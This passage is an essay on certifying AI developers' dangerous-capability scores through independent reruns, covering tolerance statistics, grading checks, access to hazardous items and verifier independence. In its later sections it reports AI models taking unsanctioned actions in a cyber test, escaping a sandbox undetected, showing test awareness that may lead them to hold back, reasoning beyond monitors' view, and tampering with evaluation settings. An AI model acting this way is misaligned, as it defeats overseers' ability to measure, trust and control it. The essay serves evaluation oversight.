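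The original Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions. If every *p*ᵢ is 0.5, the sum is 322 × 0.25 = 80.5, and the limit is 1.96 × √161 / 322, or 7.7 percentage points. If every *p*ᵢ is either 0.05 or 0.95, the sum is 15.3 and the limit is 3.4 points. A model could score about 50% in both cases, so the score alone isn't enough to predict how much it will vary. If each side averages ten runs, both limits shrink by a factor of √10, to 2.4 and 1.1 points. The auditor's 47% would be an acceptable match for 48% in all of these cases, but only narrowly when the limit is 1.1 points.

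Real models seem to be closer to the consistent case. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 79.7% of the problems. SecureBio's score of 52.0% (± 0.3 points) for GPT-5.5 suggests even greater consistency. If the 0.3 is the standard error of a ten-run average, a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, and two runs would rarely differ by more than 2.6 points. The formula gives that standard deviation if every *p*ᵢ is about 0.03 or 0.97.

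The formula accounts only for random variation between runs. If a host cuts off long answers, every run on that host will score too low, and averaging ten of them won't correct the error.

### Uncertainty about other questions

SecureBio's 0.3 points also don't tell us how GPT-5.5 would have done on 322 other virology questions of the same kind. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from new answers to the same questions *prediction noise*, and the variation from choosing different questions *data noise*. More runs reduce only the prediction noise. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the variance of an average over *R* runs, counting both kinds of noise, is

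(*σ*² + *μ*/*R*) / *n*,

where *σ*² is the variance of *p*ᵢ from question to question and *μ* is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

For GPT-5.5, *μ* would be about 0.03 and *σ*² about 0.22, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points, roughly nine times the published 0.3. Both figures can be right. Someone who wants to know how well the model answers virology questions in general needs the 2.6, while a verifier needs the 0.3 because they are asking the same 322 questions again.

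People easily confuse the margin of error for a rerun on the same problems with the margin for new problems. Zhou and colleagues show that treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent answers gives a margin about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same ones. A verifier who made this mistake when rerunning the same problems would excuse discrepancies that chance cannot explain.

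### Fixing the tolerance before the rerun

These formulas lead to a fairly simple procedure:

1. The developer hands over the complete pipeline and the marked answers from at least two runs. If the model got a question right in a fraction *q* of *R* runs, *q*(1 − *q*)*R*/(*R* − 1) estimates *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) for that question. Adding these up and dividing by *n*² gives *V*, the estimated variance of one run.
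2. Before the rerun, the parties fix how many runs the verifier will do and how to count refusals and technical errors. They set the tolerance at 1.96 × √(*V*/*R*₁ + *V*/*R*₂), where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the numbers of runs behind the developer's and the verifier's scores.
3. The verifier does all the planned runs and publishes both scores, both numbers of runs and the tolerance, whatever the outcome.

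A developer could try to widen the tolerance by submitting unusually erratic runs, so the verifier should check *V* against the new runs. The variance that chance can produce also has a ceiling of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* for an average score *s*.

The measure of agreement also has to be fixed in advance, as Zhu and Zhang's results show. Their 100 repeated rankings agreed 78% of the time if the whole ranking had to match, 95% if only the top choice counted, and 98.6% if every pair of candidates counted separately. Anyone who chose the measure afterwards could have called the same model unreliable or almost perfect. Zhu and Zhang had committed to the strictest measure and required 99%, so the model failed. But they had set that requirement without first measuring the noise, and they estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the requests would have shown that the model could not meet it. The two developer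 runs in step 1 serve as such a pilot.

With a 95% tolerance, about one honest developer in twenty will fail. A failure should therefore lead to a second, larger set of runs, also planned in advance, and a search for technical causes before anyone alleges misconduct.

A wide tolerance, by contrast, can let a false report pass. Suppose the model really averages 54% and the developer falsely reports 48%. If the parties allow 7.7 points and the verifier does one run, any score up to 55.7% will pass. Even with the most erratic model, the false report then has about a 73% chance of passing. With ten runs on each side and a tolerance of 2.4 points, it has almost no chance. Borrowing a tolerance from another field would also be risky. Applied to the reported 48%, SCORE's 15% margin for approximately reproduced effects would allow any score from 40.8% to 55.2%.

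### When a safety threshold lies inside the tolerance

Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more. The developer's ten runs average 48.0%, the verifier's ten average 50.2%, and the tolerance is 2.4 points. The result counts as reproduced, but only the verifier's average is high enough to require the safeguards.

Agreement between the scores is then not enough. The verifier has to determine whether the model's average is below 50%, and should use only the new runs, since a dishonest developer's figure would pull a combined average down. For the most erratic model, ten runs give a margin of 1.7 points either way, so the verifier's result is compatible with an average anywhere from 48.5% to 51.9%. Under a cautious rule, the verifier would treat the threshold as crossed unless this whole range was below 50%. The developer can pay for more runs to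 narrow the range.

Results close to the threshold need many more runs, because halving the margin takes four times as many. For the most erratic model, a margin of two points takes eight runs and a margin of one point takes 30. For a model whose *p*ᵢ are all 0.05 or 0.95, two and six runs are enough. Bjarnason and colleagues found the same pattern for coding agents in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). They calculated that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs and a one-point improvement about 36.

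A safety threshold is normally about an ability rather than 322 particular questions, so data noise still matters however many times the test is rerun. On a test of this size, it amounts to about five points either way. A model that scores 49% may well be as capable as one that scores 51%, so the decision about safeguards should not depend on this test alone when a score is this close to the threshold.

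### Rescoring, rerunning and regrading

Verifiers can check a score in three ways, and a report should state which of them they used.

*Rescoring* means recalculating the score from the saved answers, with the original grading program or the grades on file. The model isn't run again and the calculation involves no randomness, so the tolerance is zero. Rescoring would show if the developer had skipped answers or miscounted, but not whether the model really gave the answers in the file. For *More Context, Same Budget* (Nguy, 2026), a study of a document search method, an independent verifier recomputed the results for 7,405 questions from sealed records. The verifier could not repeat the search because the records did not include the original documents, and Nguy reports the two kinds of reproducibility separately.

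*Rerunning* means getting new answers from the model. It is the only one of these checks that needs a tolerance for variation in the model's answers. It can expose invented answers or a different model version, but not a grader that is too lenient.

*Regrading* tests robustness by having new graders, either people or a different model, mark the saved answers. The verifier should compare the grades answer by answer. If the new graders accept 15 answers that the original grader rejected, and reject 15 that it accepted, the score stays the same even though the graders disagree about 30 of the 322 answers.

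Rescoring first makes sense because it takes little effort and any mismatch is a definite error. If the rerun then falls outside the tolerance, the verifier can give the old and new answers to the same graders in random order. If the gap disappears, the original grading was probably responsible. Otherwise, the answers themselves have changed.

Comparing results question by question can also reveal faults that don't show in the average scores. If the developer's model got a question right in all ten runs and the verifier's got it wrong in all ten, a missing image, a different answer key or a different version of the model is a much more likely explanation than chance, even if both averages are 48%.

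## Does reproducibility certification suit AI tests with hazardous items?

When a developer reports a score on dangerous questions that outsiders may not read, a certificate from a trusted verifier looks like the obvious remedy. The argument for it has five premises:

1. A verifier can work with the items without adding much risk.
2. The verifier can get the same model and the rest of the evaluation pipeline.
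3. A matching score settles something that outsiders had reason to doubt.
4. The verifier can publish the certificate without helping an attacker.
5. The verifier is independent enough of the developer.

Auditors and developers both take the idea seriously. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for an audit at their second assurance level includes the sentence "We independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations." The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' industry body, describes "replication testing", meaning rerunning the developer's own tests, as one job for outside assessors.

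### Letting a verifier near the items

Secure data centres exist to protect privacy, but hazardous information differs from private information in three ways. A leaked tax return harms the taxpayer, whereas a leaked method for making a pathogen more contagious could harm people who appear in no dataset. Hazardous information can also stay sensitive for longer, since a method that works today will probably still work in twenty years, while salary data become less sensitive with time. Finally, a verifier who looks through ten thousand salaries will remember almost none of them, but a biologist who reads a correct answer about growing a virus will still know it after she leaves the data centre.

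Although every extra reader of the hazardous items adds risk, which is a good reason to keep verifiers out, a rerun needs hardly any readers. An engineer can run the test program without ever opening the file of questions. The program sends the questions to the model, passes the answers to the grader and prints a score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), allows evaluators to share even question-and-answer pairs about weapons in limited cases, with carefully vetted people who need them for a legitimate purpose. Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing an audit so that different people see different parts, and having auditors work in the company's building or on monitored devices.

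This works until somebody disputes a grade. Suppose the model's solution differs from the one in the answer key, and the grading program marks it wrong. To decide whether the grade is right, somebody who knows enough biology has to read the question, the key and the answer. The people qualified to do this would also learn the most from the material. A verifier can limit the exposure by having one specialist regrade some of the answers, but can't avoid it entirely if the certificate is to cover the grading.

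Rerunning a test of an AI agent can also do damage. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A verifier who repeated all 43 runs under the same conditions could have expected about nine more runs with such actions.

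UK AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most of its testing only after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests. These changes were clearly right, but they would make a rerun today a different test from the original. An agent may score lower just because its internet access is restricted. For such tests, the developer would have to redo its own runs in the safer environment before a verifier could certify anything.

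For question-and-answer tests, I see no such obstacle, so the premise holds as long as very few people read the items.

### Getting the same model

A verifier can only test the models that a developer hands over. With Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic bypassed UK AISI for the first time and released a model that the institute had not received for testing, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (September 2026). If a government body with more than 100 technical staff can't count on access, a small certification agency can't either.

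Even a cooperative developer may supply the wrong version. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview around its launch and tested a newer version under the same name about a month later. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a commentary on these results, notes a substantial gap between the version the institute first reviewed and the final one. A verifier who knew only the name "Mythos Preview" could have reported a failed rerun even though both scores were correct.

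Either the developer or the verifier has to host the run. If the developer hosts it, the model stays where it is, but the verifier has to make sure that nobody swaps it for another. A verifier that hosts the run needs suitable processors and enough security to protect the model file from thieves and foreign governments. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may limit what foreign nationals can see, which could rule out some of a verifier's staff. Sealed hardware would keep each side's secrets from the other, but so far it has mostly been tried on small models.

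The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a near-identical model and complete documentation are often hard to get. It also warns that a full rerun takes a lot of time and computing power, and may be impossible if it would reveal a company's trade secrets. Computing power is a constraint when testing agents that work for hours on each task, but a company that serves millions of users can easily run a few hundred questions five or ten times.

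Most of the other difficulties are smaller if the verifier comes in early. In the week of the original test, the developer still has the exact model loaded, has the prompts and the grader, and can store a copy of everything, whereas a year later it may have to reconstruct the pipeline from notes. A developer that wants its number certified can therefore meet this premise fairly easily.

A developer can decline certification. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. That would work once most developers had certificates, but while hardly any do, readers can infer very little from a missing one.

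### What a match settles

The most serious objection to certification is that it checks whether a rerun produces the same score, which few critics question. They mostly doubt that developers try hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, that the test questions measure real danger, that companies report all their results, and that models behave normally when they suspect a test. A rerun can't settle these doubts because it repeats any such faults in the original test.

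Ho and Berg question a widely used benchmark in which a model must find an error inserted into a published laboratory protocol. An attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what a good score means. Ho and Berg also think low scores are more informative than high ones, because a model that fails such tests is probably not much help to an attacker, while one that passes may not be much help either. But a developer can also get a low score by using poor prompts, and a verifier who uses the same prompts will confirm that score.

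A certificate also doesn't cover tests that a company leaves out. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 and four that OpenAI reported for o3 and o4-mini. A verifier could have certified all four of OpenAI's without learning whether it had run any others.

The evidence that AI models suspect they are being tested has become much stronger. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

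A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its answers. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure that comes closer to capturing such changes. Anthropic had an automated investigator look inside the model during its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the investigator connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice that the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much this changed the results, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), published before Mythos 5.2, listed among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

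None of this shows that a model has held back on a test of dangerous knowledge. But if one did, it would probably do so in the verifier's runs as well, and the two low scores would match. Reading the model's reasoning might not expose it either. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Agents can also tamper with a test directly, as some did in July 2026 when they interfered with evaluation settings at OpenAI.

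The objection is right about all four doubts, but a match is still useful. The simplest way for a developer to underreport a dangerous ability is to publish a false number, and a match makes this very unlikely. It also makes a wrong model version, undisclosed tools or a lucky run very unlikely. According to the Frontier Model Forum, reruns often uncover mistakes in how the developer ran the test, biases in the scoring, and a surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

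Scoring choices alone can greatly change a result. In UK AISI's least protected simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. The institute excluded runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the total. If those runs are counted, the rate falls to about 16%. Both rates are correct, and which to use depends on whether the reader expects the refusals to hold up against a determined attacker. A verifier who has the records can make sure the certificate is clear about which rate it gives.

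Nobody seems to have counted how often developers' scores on dangerous abilities fail a rerun, so nobody can say how many errors certification would catch. For now, it makes sense to rerun only the results that matter most. The Forum suggests rerunning those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Once a verifier has the model and the items in one place, trying a few stronger prompts takes little extra work. This robustness check would address one of the critics' main doubts.

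### What a certificate can safely print

Statistical offices worry about publishing statistics on small groups. If a table shows the average income of the only two dentists in a village, each can work out what the other earns. An average over a million people is safe to publish, and a total score on a hazardous test similarly reveals very little. Knowing that a model got 48% on a secret test doesn't help anyone make a pathogen, although it might help an attacker decide which model to use.

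The detailed records can be dangerous, and the model's answers may be more dangerous than the questions. For example, a correct answer to a question about why an experiment failed gives the reader the solution to a problem that the question only describes. Once the answers have been graded, the file also shows which solutions are right, so the saved answers of a model that scores 80% are a collection of expert instructions with the mistakes marked. Agent transcripts can be even more dangerous, because they may record every step of a successful attack.

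Results for each question and scores for narrow topics are less dangerous, but they can show which parts of a project a model would help with. If a certificate reported that the model had answered all five questions on one technique correctly, an attacker would know to ask it about that technique. The statisticians' rule against small groups is therefore useful here too, though for a different reason.

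This rules out the side-by-side tables that make cascad's certificates convincing. Without them, readers must take the result partly on trust, but much of the useful information is harmless to publish: the number of questions, the model version, the settings, the number of runs, both scores and the tolerance set in advance. ISED recommends that evaluators who withhold a dataset explain how they created and validated it, and perhaps publish invented examples.

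The certificate can also include a hash of the whole question file, so that nobody can later swap the questions without detection. Hashing each answer separately would be a mistake on a multiple-choice test, because anyone who had the question could hash each option and see which one matches.

A fuller version can go to a smaller audience. ISED distinguishes the public from trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations, and from developers, who may need the details to fix a weakness. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. This arrangement probably makes publishing the certificate the easiest of the five conditions to meet.

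### Who pays the verifier

A verifier of AI tests would depend more on each customer than cascad does. An author pays cascad €500, and cascad can afford to lose any one of them. The verifier would have only a handful of possible customers, because there are few developers of the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A verifier with six equally large clients would exceed both limits, since each would provide about 17%.

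Making the fee independent of the result is necessary but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the verifier still wants to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues compare the danger to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Even verifiers who take no money from developers depend on them for access to the next model.

Qualified verifiers are also scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most capable models. METR had 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would be checking. For biological tests, the verifier also needs someone who understands the biology, and some of the best candidates have already helped write the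 tests.

A developer may also control what the verifier can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a METR review from October, that Anthropic again had a veto, though it redacted nothing. Such a veto would seriously weaken a certificate, because the developer could keep readers from learning about failed reruns.

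Some of this matters less for a rerun than for a general review. A reviewer judging whether a risk is "low" can be a little generous without noticing, but a verifier who has fixed the number of runs and the tolerance in advance has much less room for leniency. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering an evaluation's plan before the results are known, as scientists often do. If the verifier publicly registers every planned rerun, it can't leave out a failed one without people noticing.

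The small pool of specialists is also less of a problem for rerunning a test than for designing a new one. Software engineers can do most of a rerun, and only the grading requires a biologist.

Payment is harder to fix. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first members. Verifiers would then no longer depend on a single client for payment, but the industry's own association would have a large part in setting up the fund. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, regulators and an industry levy as other possible sources of money, but don't choose between them because there is little evidence on which works best. Insurers look promising, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Until some such arrangement exists, a certificate should at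 least state who paid, who chose the verifier, and whether the developer could have stopped publication.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Orrin has written 200 secret questions about working with dangerous pathogens. It has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 40% or more on them. Its new model, Orrin-4, averages 31.0% over five runs, and Orrin asks a non-profit verifier to certify that score before release.

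Orrin keeps the model on its own computers. The verifier sends an engineer, who uses her own program to hash the model, the question file, the prompts and the grading program. She doesn't open the question file. Orrin and the verifier agree on five new runs, publicly register the plan, and use the variation between Orrin's runs to set a tolerance of 2.2 points.

The engineer first recalculates Orrin's score from the 1,000 saved answers. The program counted 310 as correct, which does give 31.0%. But 40 of the answers are empty because the server timed out, and the program marked them wrong. Orrin asks those questions again and the model gets 14 right, which raises the score to 324, or 32.4%. The mistake was probably honest, but it made the model look slightly safer than it was.

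The five new runs give 331 correct answers, or 33.1%. That is 0.7 points from the corrected score and well within the tolerance.

A biologist then regrades one complete run in a locked room at Orrin's office. She accepts eight answers that the program rejected and rejects four that it accepted. This raises the run's score from 33.0% to 35.0%, still below the 40% threshold. If she had read only 50 of the 200 answers, she would have seen less dangerous material, but the correction would have had a margin of error of about six points, leaving it unclear whether the properly graded score was below 40%. The verifier has to decide how many hazardous answers to have read in order to be more certain about the grading.

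The verifier could sign this statement:

> We reran Orrin's pathogen test (200 non-public questions) five times with new random seeds, on the model file that Orrin identified as Orrin-4. The average score was 33.1%, compared with the 32.4% Orrin reports over five runs. The difference is within the 2.2-point limit we registered before the rerun. Orrin first reported 31.0% because it had counted 40 failed requests as wrong answers, and it corrected the figure after we pointed this out. We used Orrin's questions, prompts, settings and grading program, on Orrin's computers, with the safety filter off and no web access. Our biologist regraded one run, which raised its score from 33.0% to 35.0%. We did not examine whether these questions measure the ability to cause harm, whether better prompts or tools would raise the score, or whether the model detected the test and gave worse answers as a result.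 We do not know what other tests Orrin ran, or whether customers will get this version of the model. Orrin chose us and paid a fixed fee in advance. It could ask us to remove hazardous details from this statement but did not, and it could not prevent publication. This statement applies only to the files whose hashes we list below.

The statement's paragraph on what the verifier did not examine is as long as any other, and Orrin's marketing department would probably prefer to leave it out. The verifier should therefore let Orrin use its name only alongside the whole statement. "Independently verified: 32.4%" would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that someone had found Orrin-4 safe.

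### Two other ways to check Orrin

Orrin could instead let SecureBio test the model on questions that Orrin has never seen. NIST has started a similar programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. If Orrin-4 did better than most virologists on SecureBio's test, a regulator would learn more about the danger from that result than from the 32.4%. But the test would not show whether the 32.4% was correct, and nobody would have found the 40 failed requests.

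If the model runs on Orrin's computers, Orrin could record SecureBio's questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without permission.

Orrin could also run its own test in sealed hardware, as in the audits of Schnabl and colleagues, and publish a signed score without showing the questions to outsiders. But if the program counted failed requests as wrong answers, the hardware would still sign the resulting score.

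| Possible problem | Certified rerun | Test run by its owner | Signed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin invents its score | Very likely to expose it | Leaves Orrin's score unchecked | Exposes it |
| Orrin's program miscounts | Exposes it if the verifier checks the saved answers | Leaves Orrin's score unchecked | Signs the wrong score |
| Orrin's prompts are weak | Repeats them | Can use better ones | Repeats them |
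| Orrin's questions are poor | Repeats them | Uses different ones | Repeats them |
| The model holds back | Probably gets the same low score | May also get a low score | Signs the low score |
| More people see hazardous items | A few of the verifier's staff | Orrin's staff, if they record the questions | Nobody, unless the hardware fails |

A regulator that could use only one of these checks to learn how dangerous Orrin-4 is should choose the test run by its owner, SecureBio. But Orrin's promise of stronger safeguards depends on Orrin's own test, so somebody has to check the 32.4% to show whether Orrin kept that promise. A certified rerun is the better way to do this for now, because sealed hardware struggles with large models and the engineer who looks through the saved answers in a rerun may notice that 40 of them are empty.
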